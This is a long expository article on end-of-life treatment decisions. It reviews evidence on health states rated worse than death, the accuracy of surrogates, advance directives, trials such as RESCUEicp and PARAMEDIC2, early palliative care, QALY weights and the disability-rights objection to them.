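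Questions about treatment and its result come closer to a real decision. Hakimjavadi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive and Functional Decline Among Long-Term Care Residents*, cite a survey by Fried and colleagues of older adults with life-limiting illness. In that survey, 74.4% said they would decline treatment that could prolong life but leave them with functional impairment, and 88.8% said they would decline it if the result was severe cognitive impairment. But Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, cite evidence that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers even a 1% chance of a state they consider acceptable. For these people, the quality of survival matters more than its probability, and a record of whether the patient lived doesn't include that quality.

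The circumstances people imagine also affect how they judge a health state. *Does context matter?* reports an experiment in Australia, Ireland and the United Kingdom in which people chose between descriptions of health, a method health economists use to calculate QALY weights. From these choices, the researchers calculated the share of all describable health states that would count as worse than being dead. With no context, the share was 15.5% in Australia, 12.2% in the UK and 5.3% in Ireland. When the researchers added that the person had three months to live and limited support, the shares rose to 32.5%, 24.6% and 14.7%. The health states were the same in both versions, so better support at home might make some of them more acceptable even if the patient's physical condition stayed the same.

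### How long people live in such states

Severe impairment is common at the end of life and can last. Hakimjavadi and colleagues used the records of 120,238 people aged 65 or older who entered long-term care homes in Ontario between 2013 and 2018. They counted an impairment only if it lasted until the person died or the study ended. Among residents who did not have each impairment on arrival, 20.0% lost the ability to make everyday decisions, 7.7% lost the ability to communicate, 32.8% lost control of bowel or bladder, and 13.4% came to depend on others for everything, including eating.

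Half of the residents who became totally dependent died within 45 days, but 21.2% lived for more than a year. Of those who could no longer make decisions, 42.3% lived for more than a year. Even among residents with orders against both resuscitation and transfer to a hospital, 38.9% lived that long. A person with such orders can live a long time without needing either intervention.

These records show how many people live in states that others have rated as worse than death. They don't record whether the residents agreed, and many could no longer have answered. A hospital database would count each additional year only as survival.

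### Adapting to disability

Most of Rubin's patients were imagining the states they rated, and people are poor at predicting how they will feel after a major change. For their 1999 article "The Disability Paradox," the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. More than half of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders tend to assume it is poor.

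Comparisons often find that healthy people judge life with severe illness more harshly than patients do. When researchers in the 1990s asked several groups of about 50 adults the same questions, 49% of healthy people over 65 rated a severe stroke as worse than death, against 29% of people who had survived a stroke. For permanent coma, the figures were 57% among the healthy older people and 28% among nursing home residents. Daily Briefing mentions a 2004 study with a wider gap. Most healthy people said they would refuse treatment to prolong a life of low quality, while almost all dying people who were living such a life said they would accept it, even if it gave them only a few more days.

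Part of the gap may come from who gets interviewed rather than from adaptation. People who found their condition unbearable may have refused treatment and died before anyone could interview them, and those too ill or confused to answer are also missing. Stroke survivors who can complete a questionnaire have probably had milder strokes than the one they were asked to imagine. A stronger design would question the same people before and after they became disabled, but few people know in advance that they will become disabled.

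Adaptation also has limits. Some of the ventilator-dependent people whom Huttmann and colleagues interviewed had lived with a tracheostomy and would still have chosen death over it. No one can adapt to permanent unconsciousness, because there is no experience to adjust to. A low rating of coma is a judgment about what makes life worth continuing, and the patient can't later discover that coma feels better than expected.

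The experience of intensive care can make people more or less willing to return. Donaldson, Keywood and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 former patients for *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well*. Of the 25 who completed a questionnaire about their memories, 22 remembered delusions and 13 had thought that someone was trying to hurt them. One participant stayed angry with her husband for half a year because she had hallucinated that he had abandoned her in Canada. Another remembered begging a nurse to turn the machine off. Others valued the staff and felt safe.

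The researchers then asked what chance of survival each person would need to go through it again. The median answer was 30%, the middle half of the answers lay between 5% and 50%, and the full range was 1% to 90%. One participant would not go through it again at any odds. These were survivors, mostly recruited through follow-up clinics and support groups, so the median should not be a cut-off for anyone else. The spread is more informative, because two people with the same prognosis and first-hand knowledge of the treatment can reasonably make opposite choices.

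### Mood and the choice of treatment

In *Older patients and intensive care*, Rosada, Ferizaj and colleagues (2026) asked 161 patients on a geriatric ward in Berlin about five measures: resuscitation, ventilation, artificial feeding, dialysis and admission to intensive care. The patients' average age was 82, and most needed substantial help with daily activities. A third (33.8%) wanted all five measures, 14.3% refused them all, and about half wanted some but not others. Patients accepted intensive care most often (74.4%) and artificial feeding least often (46.6%).

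Emotional distress was the strongest predictor of refusal. An increase of one standard deviation in distress was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of accepting treatment. In the researchers' model, if a patient with average distress had a 60% chance of accepting ventilation, an otherwise similar patient whose distress was one standard deviation higher would have about a 33% chance. A heavier burden of illness and worse physical or mental function also went with refusal, though less strongly. Having a partner, children or friends made no clear difference.

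Depression may have led some of these patients to refuse treatment they would otherwise have wanted. The same bleak prospects may also have caused both the distress and the refusal, and a survey taken at one moment can't tell which explanation is right. Rosada and colleagues recommend treating the distress and asking again when the decision can wait. Doctors could stop treatment too soon if they acted on the first answer, but they would override many considered decisions if they dismissed every distressed patient's refusal.

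The survey also leaves out the patients for whom the question is hardest, because about half of those on the ward had cognitive function too poor to take part. Of those who did, 35.7% had never thought about life-sustaining treatment before, and 73.1% would rather leave the decision to someone else, naming doctors and relatives equally often. Many patients may therefore have no settled preference about treatment and may be choosing only whom to trust with the decision.

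### SUPPORT: telling doctors what patients want

Knowing a patient's wishes helps only if doctors act on them. An American project called SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, first measured how often this happened and then tried to improve it. Connors, Dawson and colleagues published the results in 1995 in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. The project enrolled 9,105 adults with at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses at five teaching hospitals, and 47% of them died within six months.

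The researchers spent the first two years observing 4,301 patients without intervening. When a patient wanted to avoid resuscitation, the doctor knew it in only 47% of cases. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. Among patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Of the patients who were conscious before dying in the hospital, half had been in moderate to severe pain at least half the time, according to their families. Relatives may misjudge pain, but even with a sizeable error, many of these patients would still have been in considerable pain.

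For the next two years, the researchers ran a controlled trial with another 4,804 patients. They randomly assigned groups of doctors, by specialty, to continue as usual or to receive help. Doctors assigned to receive help got forecasts of the patient's chance of surviving to each day up to six months, the likely result of resuscitation, and the chance of severe disability at two months. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to learn what the patient wanted, explain the likely outcomes, encourage pain control and help everyone plan ahead.

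The intervention failed on all five of its targets. In the results below, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and the range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, which contains the values reasonably compatible with the data:

- writing or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders: 1.02 (0.90 to 1.15)
- doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want resuscitation: 1.22 (0.99 to 1.49)
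- days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death: 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07)
- reported pain: 1.15 (1.00 to 1.33)
- use of hospital resources: 1.05 (0.99 to 1.12)

Doctors' knowledge may have improved somewhat, because most of that interval lies above 1. Any improvement did not carry over into care, where the time patients spent in intensive care, on ventilators or in comas fell by 13% at most. Pain was, if anything, slightly worse. With the intervention, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctors, compared with 37% without it.

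Researchers have argued ever since about why. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* considers eleven explanations, including that doctors found the nurses too easy to ignore, that the approach was too polite, and that it needed to start earlier in patients' illnesses. Another is that usual care was not seriously flawed, which is hard to reconcile with the pain that families reported. A more troubling explanation is that the project was wrong to try to improve dying patients' care through individual decisions. If hospitals keep treating by default, a better-informed doctor still has to interrupt a routine that everyone else is following.

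In SUPPORT, the doctors in the intervention group had much of the information a modern mortality predictor offers, and a nurse to report the patient's wishes. Their patients were still treated much like those in the control group, so better information was not enough to improve decisions, though it may be necessary.

More recent figures suggest that the gap has not closed. In *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, Sviri, Nagata and colleagues (2026) cite a study from several hospitals in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. They also describe a survey in which relatives of intensive care patients aged 80 or older ranked the patient's comfort as their most important value and preserving life at all costs as their least important. Nearly 30% of the patients still received life-prolonging treatment for more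 than a week, and about half of those died in the hospital.

### How well surrogates know the patient

Researchers measure how well surrogates predict patients' choices by giving both the same hypothetical cases. In one, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake, and doctors need to know whether to restart the heart if it stops. The patient answers, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer.

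David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies in a 2006 review, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. Random guessing would be right on half of all yes-or-no questions, so close relatives improve on chance by less than one might hope. Several studies found that doctors did worse.

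The usual remedies are to let patients choose their surrogates and to have the two discuss the patient's wishes. Chosen surrogates were no more accurate than relatives assigned by law. The evidence on discussion is mixed. Pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than pairs who had not, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies of patients with some form of cognitive impairment, includes a 1994 study by Sulmasy that linked prior discussion to markedly better predictions. In a 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. Across all the studies in the later review, the median agreement was 71%, close to the older figure, but individual results ranged from 33% to 100%.

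How far to trust a surrogate depends on more than the surrogate's accuracy. Let a be the probability that a surrogate predicts correctly, whichever choice the patient would make, and b the share of patients in the same condition who would refuse treatment. If the surrogate reports that the patient would refuse, the probability that this is true is

p = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

With a at 68% and b at 50%, p is also 68%. If 80% of patients in that condition would refuse, p rises to 89%. If only 20% would, p falls to 35%, so a surrogate who predicts refusal is more likely wrong than right. By the earlier comparison of errors, one relative's word could justify stopping in a condition that most people dread, even if wrongly stopping is three times as bad as wrongly continuing, but it would not justify stopping in a condition that most people accept, even if the two errors were equally bad.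 Real surrogates may predict one choice better than the other, and some have a letter or a vivid conversation to go on, which would change these results.

Surrogates also tend to think they know more than they do. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analyzed answers from 667 people aged 50 or older in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same questions. More than 80% believed that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Between 35% and 81% were correct, depending on the question. On three questions about specific treatments, participants got an average of 1.9 right. People who felt confident predicted better than those who didn't, but confidence could still discourage couples from having a conversation they need.

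Among the same couples, 94.6% of people would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they had lost the ability to decide and doctors thought recovery unlikely, but 63.3% wanted resuscitation in their current state of health. A surrogate who remembers only that a husband "didn't want machines" has forgotten the condition he attached.

### Surrogates' own values

One reason for the errors is that surrogates' own wishes influence their answers. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people sincerely believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set their own aside. Even surrogates who understood what their partner valued could predict wrongly if the two differed in their willingness to take risks.

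In an experiment that Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026, nearly 6,000 people each read short descriptions of two unconscious 85-year-olds with a sudden, severe illness, one of whom had dementia. The researchers randomly varied other details, such as the treatment and whether the patient had left an advance directive. Respondents endorsed life-sustaining treatment for 39.8% of patients with normal cognition and 21.5% of those with dementia, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). Respondents who would want such treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient.

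Even when the patient's written directive asked for life-sustaining treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. They may have been trying to spare the patient suffering, or may have wrongly assumed that nobody with dementia can have a good life. The descriptions did not state how severe the dementia was or how likely the patient was to survive, so respondents had to guess, and they were not deciding about someone they loved.

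Surrogates can also err by choosing treatment the patient doesn't want. In an earlier experiment, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues found that respondents more often chose unwanted life-extending treatment for patients without dementia than for patients with it (*How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*). When the patient's wishes were unclear, respondents leaned toward what they would want themselves. A hospital that defers to surrogates will therefore overtreat some patients and undertreat others, and pushing all surrogates in one direction would help one group and harm the other.

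### Whether preferences last

Even a perfect surrogate or a clear document could convey a wish the patient no longer holds. The 70% figure for stable preferences that Prince and colleagues cite goes back to a 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time. Seriously ill people tended to be more consistent than healthy older people, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it.

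The individual preferences behind these averages can change considerably. In a study described by Sviri and colleagues, more than a third of outpatients with advanced lung disease, heart failure or kidney failure changed their minds about resuscitation or ventilation at least once within a year. Changes in health, mobility, mood or marital status are reasons to ask patients again what they want.

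Patients' answers can change for different reasons. One patient may have adapted to a disability and come to want more treatment, another may have grown tired of hospitals, and a third may have given little thought to either answer. Nobody can ask a patient who has since lost the ability to decide why their answer changed, so it matters when and in what circumstances they gave a recorded preference.

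### Whether directives change care

In *Advance Directives and Outcomes of Surrogate Decision Making before Death* (2010), Maria Silveira, Scott Kim and Kenneth Langa studied the effects of advance directives in the records of 3,746 Americans aged 60 or older who had died. They used interviews with relatives or others who knew the deceased. Of those who died, 42.5% had needed decisions about treatment near the end of life, and 70.3% of that group could not make the decisions themselves. About two-thirds of those who couldn't decide had a directive.

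Nearly all the living wills asked for limited or comfort care. Relatives reported that 83.2% of the people who had asked for limited care received it, and that 97.1% of those who had asked for comfort care received that. Only ten people had asked for all possible treatment, and five of them got it, but the group is too small to show whether such requests are usually followed. The results look encouraging for people who want less treatment. However, all the figures depend on relatives' memories, and people who write living wills may have families and doctors who would have followed their wishes anyway.

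*The impact of advance care planning on end of life care in elderly patients* (Karen Detering and colleagues, 2010) describes a randomized trial of 309 inpatients aged 80 or older at a Melbourne hospital. They were assigned to usual care or to conversations with a trained facilitator, who helped them think through their goals, name a surrogate and record their wishes. Within six months, 56 of the patients had died. Staff had known and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who died in the planning group (86%), compared with 8 of the 27 in the usual-care group (30%). Relatives of those who died had less stress, anxiety and depression if the patient had been in the planning group.

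This is a much better result than SUPPORT's. The difference may lie in the intensity of the program, the hospital's commitment to it or the patients, who were older and could all take part in the conversations. The result rests on 56 deaths in one hospital. The main measure also required that someone knew the patient's wishes. The program was bound to improve that knowledge, so the figures exaggerate how much treatment changed. A patient in the usual-care group could have received the right care and still not met the measure because no one had recorded a wish for it.

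Directives seem to have had less effect once patients reached intensive care. Sviri and colleagues describe a study of patients aged 80 or older in 24 Canadian units, where having a directive did little to limit life-sustaining treatment or shorten the time from admission to death. Directives may have kept some patients out of intensive care altogether. For those who were admitted, a typical directive may not have fitted their situation, in which treatment had some chance of success and the family and doctors had to decide whether that chance was enough.

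By 2021, some leading figures in the field had lost faith in advance care planning. The palliative care physicians Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold argued in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* that decades of research had not shown that planning brings treatment into line with patients' goals. In their view, it assumes that people can foresee choices that are in fact uncertain, emotional and changeable. It also depends on six steps: the patient has to form a preference and express it, someone has to record it, the record has to reach the right hospital, the surrogate has to understand it, and the doctors have to follow it. If each step succeeded 85% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only 38% of the time. The three physicians wanted more effort to go into helping patients, surrogates and doctors make good decisions when the need arises.

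Defenders replied that this test was too narrow. Planning can prepare a family for a decision even if it does not settle the decision in advance, and a randomized trial may miss benefits that take years to appear. They could point to a 2021 review of trials by Ryan McMahan, Ismael Tellez and Rebecca Sudore, who found more consistent benefits for communication and surrogates' distress than for the treatment patients received. Both sides want better conversations, and neither expects a form completed years earlier to decide a hard case alone. They disagree about how much money and staff time the earlier conversations deserve.

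### What could take the place of survival

If a designer tried to make survival a more complete goal by subtracting points for the states that most of Rubin's patients rated as equal to or worse than death, the penalty would contradict the ratings of the remaining patients. About 70% rated permanent dependence on a ventilator that way, but the other 30%, or some 54 of 180, did not. The penalty would also apply predictions by people who had mostly never lived in that state to patients who might adapt to it.

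Rewarding a program for treating everyone less aggressively would not solve the problem either. In Berlin, offering all five measures to everyone would have matched the full wishes of a third of the patients, and offering none would have matched those of one in seven. Both policies would have been wrong in some respect for the remaining half. A program could do better only if it had information about the individual patient, but the information that doctors, relatives and documents provide is often late, incomplete or mixed with other people's preferences.

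## Trials in which more patients survived with severe disability

The patients in Rubin's survey were mostly rating states they had never lived in. Randomized trials can show how many people a treatment leaves in such states. In two large trials, one of brain surgery and one of adrenaline, treatment saved lives, but many of the additional survivors were severely disabled.

### Surgery for a swollen brain

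After a severe head injury, the brain can swell inside the skull. The rising pressure cuts off its blood supply, and the patient may die. Doctors first use sedation, ventilation and drugs to bring the pressure down. If these fail, a surgeon can perform a decompressive craniectomy, removing a large section of skull and opening the membrane beneath it to give the brain room. The operation relieves the pressure but can't restore tissue the injury has already destroyed, so doctors had long worried that it would mainly produce more survivors in a vegetative state.

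The RESCUEicp trial tested the operation as a last resort. Between 2004 and 2014, researchers at 52 hospitals in 20 countries enrolled 408 patients aged 10 to 65 whose pressure had stayed dangerously high for at least an hour despite earlier treatment. They randomly assigned half to surgery and half to continued medical care, which for most included barbiturates, drugs that lower the brain's need for oxygen. They graded each patient on a scale from death to full recovery. On this scale, people with lower severe disability depend on others for care. Those with upper severe disability can manage at home but need help with travel or shopping, and those with moderate disability are independent outside the home too.

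| Outcome | Surgery, 6 months | Medical care, 6 months | Surgery, 12 months | Medical care, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 26.9% | 48.9% | 30.4% | 52.0% |
| Vegetative state | 8.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Lower severe disability | 21.9% | 14.4% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Upper severe disability | 15.4% | 8.0% | 13.4% | 3.9% |
| Moderate disability | 23.4% | 19.7% | 22.2% | 20.1% |
| Good recovery | 4.0% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 8.4% |

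For every 100 patients, surgery produced about 22 more survivors at six months. Six of the 22 were in a vegetative state, eight depended on others for care, and eight could at least manage at home. These are differences between the groups, so they can't show which particular patients survived because of the operation.

The benefit of surgery shrank toward the better end of the scale. The odds of being alive at six months were 2.6 times as high with surgery as with medical care. The odds of being at least able to manage at home were 1.4 times as high, and the odds of moderate disability or better were almost the same in both groups. The researchers had planned to summarize the effect as a single ratio for the whole scale, but a statistical check showed that none fitted the data.

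Results after surgery continued to improve after six months, so the six-month results underestimated its benefit. At 12 months, surgery still led to about 22 more survivors per 100 patients, 13 of whom could at least manage at home. *Evaluation of Outcomes Among Patients With Traumatic Intracranial Hypertension* (2022) followed the same patients to 24 months, when 33.5% of the surgical group and 54.0% of the medical group had died. Between six and 24 months, 30% of the surgical group improved by at least one grade, compared with 14% of the medical group. Of the 21 additional survivors per 100 at two years, four were in a vegetative state and eight had only moderate disability.

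How good the operation looks also depends on which outcomes count as favorable. Researchers usually count moderate disability or better, but the RESCUEicp team decided in advance to include upper severe disability because they expected so many poor outcomes. By their definition, 42.8% of surgical patients and 34.6% of medical patients had favorable outcomes at six months, a difference that chance could explain. Under the usual definition, the figures would have been 27.4% and 26.6%. *Guidelines for the Management of Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2020) points out that DECRA, an earlier craniectomy trial, defined favorable outcomes differently from RESCUEicp, so readers can't directly compare the two trials' rates.

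DECRA had tested the operation as an early treatment. Surgeons operated within the first 72 hours, after the pressure had been moderately high for as little as 15 minutes. At six months, 19% of the surgical patients and 18% of the others had died, and the surgical group was more disabled overall. *Decompressive craniectomy in trauma* concludes that early surgery is no better than medical treatment for these patients, but that surgery as a last resort substantially reduces deaths.

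One weakness of RESCUEicp is that 37% of the patients assigned to medical care later had the operation anyway, which probably made its effect look smaller. The clinical teams also knew which treatment each patient was getting, although the people who graded the outcomes did not. According to *Deciding Under Uncertainty*, another trial on this scale is unlikely, so relatives may have to rely on these figures for a long time. They will usually be deciding for a young adult who cannot speak and may never have discussed brain injury with anyone.

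### Adrenaline for cardiac arrest

Paramedics have given adrenaline (epinephrine) to people in cardiac arrest for more than 50 years. The drug narrows blood vessels, which drives more blood into the heart muscle during chest compressions and makes the heart more likely to restart. It may also reduce blood flow through the smallest vessels of the brain, which is already short of oxygen.

*Cost-effectiveness of adrenaline for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* reports on PARAMEDIC2, a trial that compared adrenaline with a placebo in 8,014 adults. Five British ambulance services treated them between December 2014 and October 2017. If chest compressions and electric shocks had failed, a paramedic opened a pack of syringes containing either adrenaline or salt water. The packs looked identical, so the paramedics did not know which they were giving. The results below are percentages of all the patients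 in each group.

| Outcome | Adrenaline | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Heart restarted before hospital | 36.3% | 11.7% |
| Survived to hospital admission | 23.8% | 8.0% |
| Alive at 30 days | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Left hospital with a favorable neurological outcome | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Left hospital with severe impairment | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Adrenaline tripled the chance that the heart would restart, but most of those patients died in the hospital. Paramedics had to give it to 112 patients to prevent one death at 30 days. The researchers counted an outcome as favorable if the survivor had at most moderate disability. Survivors with severe impairment needed help at least to walk and attend to bodily needs. The adrenaline group had 36 more survivors at discharge, with 23 more who had severe impairment and 13 more who had a favorable outcome. Chance could explain the difference of 13, since the data were compatible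 with anything from a 14% reduction to a 61% increase in the odds of a favorable outcome.

Among survivors, 31% of the adrenaline group and 18% of the placebo group had severe impairment. This comparison can't show that adrenaline damages the brain, because the drug changed who survived. It may have saved people whose brains had already gone too long without oxygen, and who would have died with the placebo. Under either explanation, more people would survive with severe impairment.

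Before the trial, patients and members of the public told the researchers that survival with a favorable neurological outcome mattered more to them than survival alone. The researchers still made survival at 30 days the primary outcome, and adrenaline improved it. At three months, 82 patients in the adrenaline group and 63 in the placebo group had a favorable neurological outcome. This difference was larger than at discharge but could still have been due to chance. Resuscitation guidelines continued to recommend the drug.

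A paramedic can't ask a person in cardiac arrest which outcome they fear more, so an ambulance service needs one rule for nearly everyone. Someone who would accept survival in any condition should want adrenaline, but a person who considers severe impairment worse than death might not, because about two of every three additional survivors were severely impaired.

### Early palliative care

More treatment doesn't always lengthen life. Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and distress and to help patients make decisions, and it can be given alongside treatment for the disease itself. In *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (2010), Temel, Greer and colleagues described a trial in Boston of 151 people recently diagnosed with advanced lung cancer. All of them received standard cancer care. Half were also assigned to see a palliative care specialist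 within three weeks and then at least monthly until they died.

After 12 weeks, the palliative care group had better quality of life, and 16% had symptoms of depression, compared with 38% of the standard group. Among the patients who died during the study, 33% of the palliative care group and 54% of the standard group had received aggressive care near the end. The researchers defined this as chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life, no hospice care, or hospice care that began three days or less before death. Although fewer of its patients received aggressive care, the palliative care group had a median survival of 11.6 months, compared with 8.9 months in the standard group.

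The longer survival surprised many doctors, but the trial does not show that less aggressive treatment caused it. The two groups began with similar cancer treatments, but the palliative care group also had extra appointments and closer attention to symptoms, and its patients had less depression. Temel and colleagues suggested that better mood and quality of life might explain the difference, and called for further study. They designed the trial to measure quality of life, ran it at one hospital, and could not hide from patients or doctors who was receiving palliative care.

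Later trials had conflicting results on survival. *Individualized approach to palliative care integration* describes ENABLE III, in which 63% of patients who started palliative care soon after diagnosis were alive at one year, compared with 48% of those who started three months later. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Early Interdisciplinary Supportive Care in Patients With Previously Untreated Metastatic Esophagogastric Cancer*, found longer survival in Beijing when dietitians and psychologists joined the cancer team. But a larger French trial of cancers of the upper digestive tract found no survival benefit. Adenis (2024), in *Early palliative care and overall survival*, reported median survival of 7.0 months for the 233 patients assigned to early palliative care and 8.6 months for the 237 assigned to standard care. Over the whole follow-up, the death rates were almost equal, with a ratio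 of 1.04 (0.86 to 1.26).

A lung cancer trial in Mexico found longer survival with early palliative care, as the Boston trial had, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for cancer treatment and physical fitness. *Early Incorporation to Palliative Care* (2024), by Allende, Turcott and colleagues, reported median survival of 18.1 months with early palliative care and 10.5 months without it, among 146 patients. Nine patients in the standard group and only three in the palliative care group received no cancer treatment, and the untreated patients typically died within about a month. Quality of life did not differ clearly between the groups.

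Reviewers who pooled four trials with 800 patients could not tell whether early palliative care lengthened or shortened survival. There is better evidence that palliative care improves quality of life. *Palliative Care Offers Substantial Benefits, But Improved Survival Not One of Them*, in Oncology Nursing News, reported on an analysis of 43 trials in patients with life-limiting illnesses, which found that palliative care improved quality of life but not survival. The improvement isn't always large or lasting. *Early Integrated Palliative Care in Patients With Advanced Cancer*, a trial of 144 patients, found better quality of life in the palliative care group at 18 months but not at 12 or 24.

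If a treatment improves life without shortening it, nobody has to decide how much time is worth giving up for better quality of life. With craniectomy, people do have to decide, and health economists developed the QALY partly to make such decisions explicit.

### How a QALY is calculated

To calculate QALYs, an economist multiplies the time a patient spends in each state of health by a weight for that state, and adds up the results:

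QALYs = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + w₃t₃ + …

Here t is the number of years in a state and w is its weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Someone who lives two years at 0.7 and then three years at 0.4 has 1.4 + 1.2 = 2.6 QALYs. The benefit of a treatment is the difference between the QALYs patients can expect with it and without it. Economists usually also count later years slightly less than earlier ones.

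The weights come from asking people to make choices. In a time trade-off, an interviewer might ask someone to compare ten years in a certain state of health with a shorter life in full health, then shorten the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. If the person considers ten years of needing daily care equal to four years in full health, the weight is 4/10, or 0.4.

In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living in the health state for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p but otherwise kills immediately. The interviewer changes p until the person has no preference between the two, and that value of p is the state's weight. Someone who would take the treatment only if its chance of success were at least 80% gives the state a weight of 0.8.

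The two methods can give different weights for the same state because the answers also depend on how people feel about risk and about the future. In a standard gamble, people who dislike risk demand a high chance of success before they gamble with their lives, which raises the state's weight. In a time trade-off, people who care little about the distant future give up later years easily, which lowers it.

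Neither of these questions works for a state that someone considers worse than death, because they would give up all ten years to avoid it. In one version of the time trade-off, the interviewer therefore adds ten years of full health before the ten years in the bad state, and asks how many years of full health alone would be equally good. If the answer is x, then x = 10 + 10w, so

w = (x − 10)/10

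A person who considers this 20-year life equal to five healthy years gives the state a weight of −0.5. In effect, they would give up five healthy years to avoid ten years in that state. Two years in the state then count as −1 QALY, so a treatment that adds only those years scores lower than letting the patient die.

Most official weights come from the general public. For the long-standing British set, researchers in the 1990s asked about 3,000 people to rate combinations of problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The worst combination received an average score of −0.594, though some respondents rated it well above zero.

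### Scoring the surgery trial three ways

The score for the six-month results of RESCUEicp depends heavily on the weight given to each outcome. The table below shows the results scored with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and with two sets of illustrative weights. The second set gives the most severe disabilities lower values than death.

| Outcome | Survival only | No negative weights | Some negative weights |
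|---|---|---|---|
| Death | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegetative state | +100 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lower severe disability | +100 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Upper severe disability | +100 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Moderate disability | +100 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Good recovery | +100 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average score, surgery** | **46** | **0.29** | **0.16** |
| **Average score, medical care** | **2** | **0.25** | **0.19** |

Each average is the sum of every outcome's share of patients multiplied by its score. With some negative weights, the calculation for surgery is

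0.085 × (−0.5) + 0.219 × (−0.2) + 0.154 × 0.3 + 0.234 × 0.7 + 0.040 × 1 ≈ 0.16

Surgery scores 44 points higher than medical care under the survival-only reward, but only about 0.03 higher under the weights with no negative values. Under the weights with negative values, medical care scores about 0.03 higher. The patients and their outcomes are the same in all three columns, so the better treatment depends on whose weights are used.

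The order reverses, and medical care comes out ahead, if the weights for the vegetative state and lower severe disability both fall below about −0.19 and the other weights in the middle column stay the same. In the time trade-off above, someone would give those weights if they would give up about two healthy years to avoid ten years of depending on others for care, which is not an extreme view.

The two weighted comparisons are also much less certain than the first. The survival-only advantage of 44 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 63, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The interval for surgery's advantage runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.10 with no negative weights and from −0.11 to 0.05 with some negative weights, and both intervals include zero. A survival-only reward makes surgery look clearly better because it leaves out disability, and surgery's advantage is uncertain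 once disability is counted.

The ranking also depends on when outcomes are measured. With the same negative weights, surgery scores 0.23 and medical care 0.20 at 12 months, so surgery now ranks higher. Both differences are small, and basing a rule on either would be premature. Still, a program trained on six-month outcomes could learn to prefer the opposite treatment from one trained on 12-month outcomes, even with the same patients and weights.

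These scores describe patients at one point in time, so they are not full QALYs. To calculate QALYs, an economist would need to estimate how long patients live in each state and how often they move between states. A patient who is dependent on others for six months and then independent for 30 years should not count the same as one who remains dependent for life. Because many of the trial's patients were in their twenties and thirties, the estimate would depend heavily on years nobody had yet observed.

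### The disability-rights objection

Suppose two people need the same operation, which would give each of them ten more years. One would live those years in full health, and the other with a lasting disability that has a QALY weight of 0.6. The operation produces ten QALYs for the first person and six for the second. If a health service pays for whatever yields the most QALYs for its money, the disabled person has a weaker claim to have their life saved. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987), since someone who already has the misfortune of a disability suffers a second misfortune because of it.

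Disability advocates also object that the weights come mostly from people who do not have the disabilities they rate. In 2019, the National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, argued in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* that public programs should not rely on QALYs to decide what to cover.

American law has moved in the same direction for decades. In 1992, the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to rank treatments for its Medicaid program, which covers people on low incomes. The state had based the ranking partly on a telephone survey about quality of life, and federal officials thought the results reflected prejudice against disabled people. Oregon changed its method and won approval the next year.

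The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal program mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or pays for. It also bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which the act created, from using such a threshold to recommend care. Neither provision stops researchers from calculating QALYs or private insurers from considering them.

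A 2024 Department of Health and Human Services rule applies more directly to patient care. Organizations that receive the department's funding, including most hospitals, may not deny disabled people equal access to a service by using a tool that places less value on extending their lives because of their disability. The rule covers withdrawing services as well as providing them. It doesn't name the QALY, but a hospital that used fixed disability weights to decide who should stay on a ventilator would be taking a clear legal risk.

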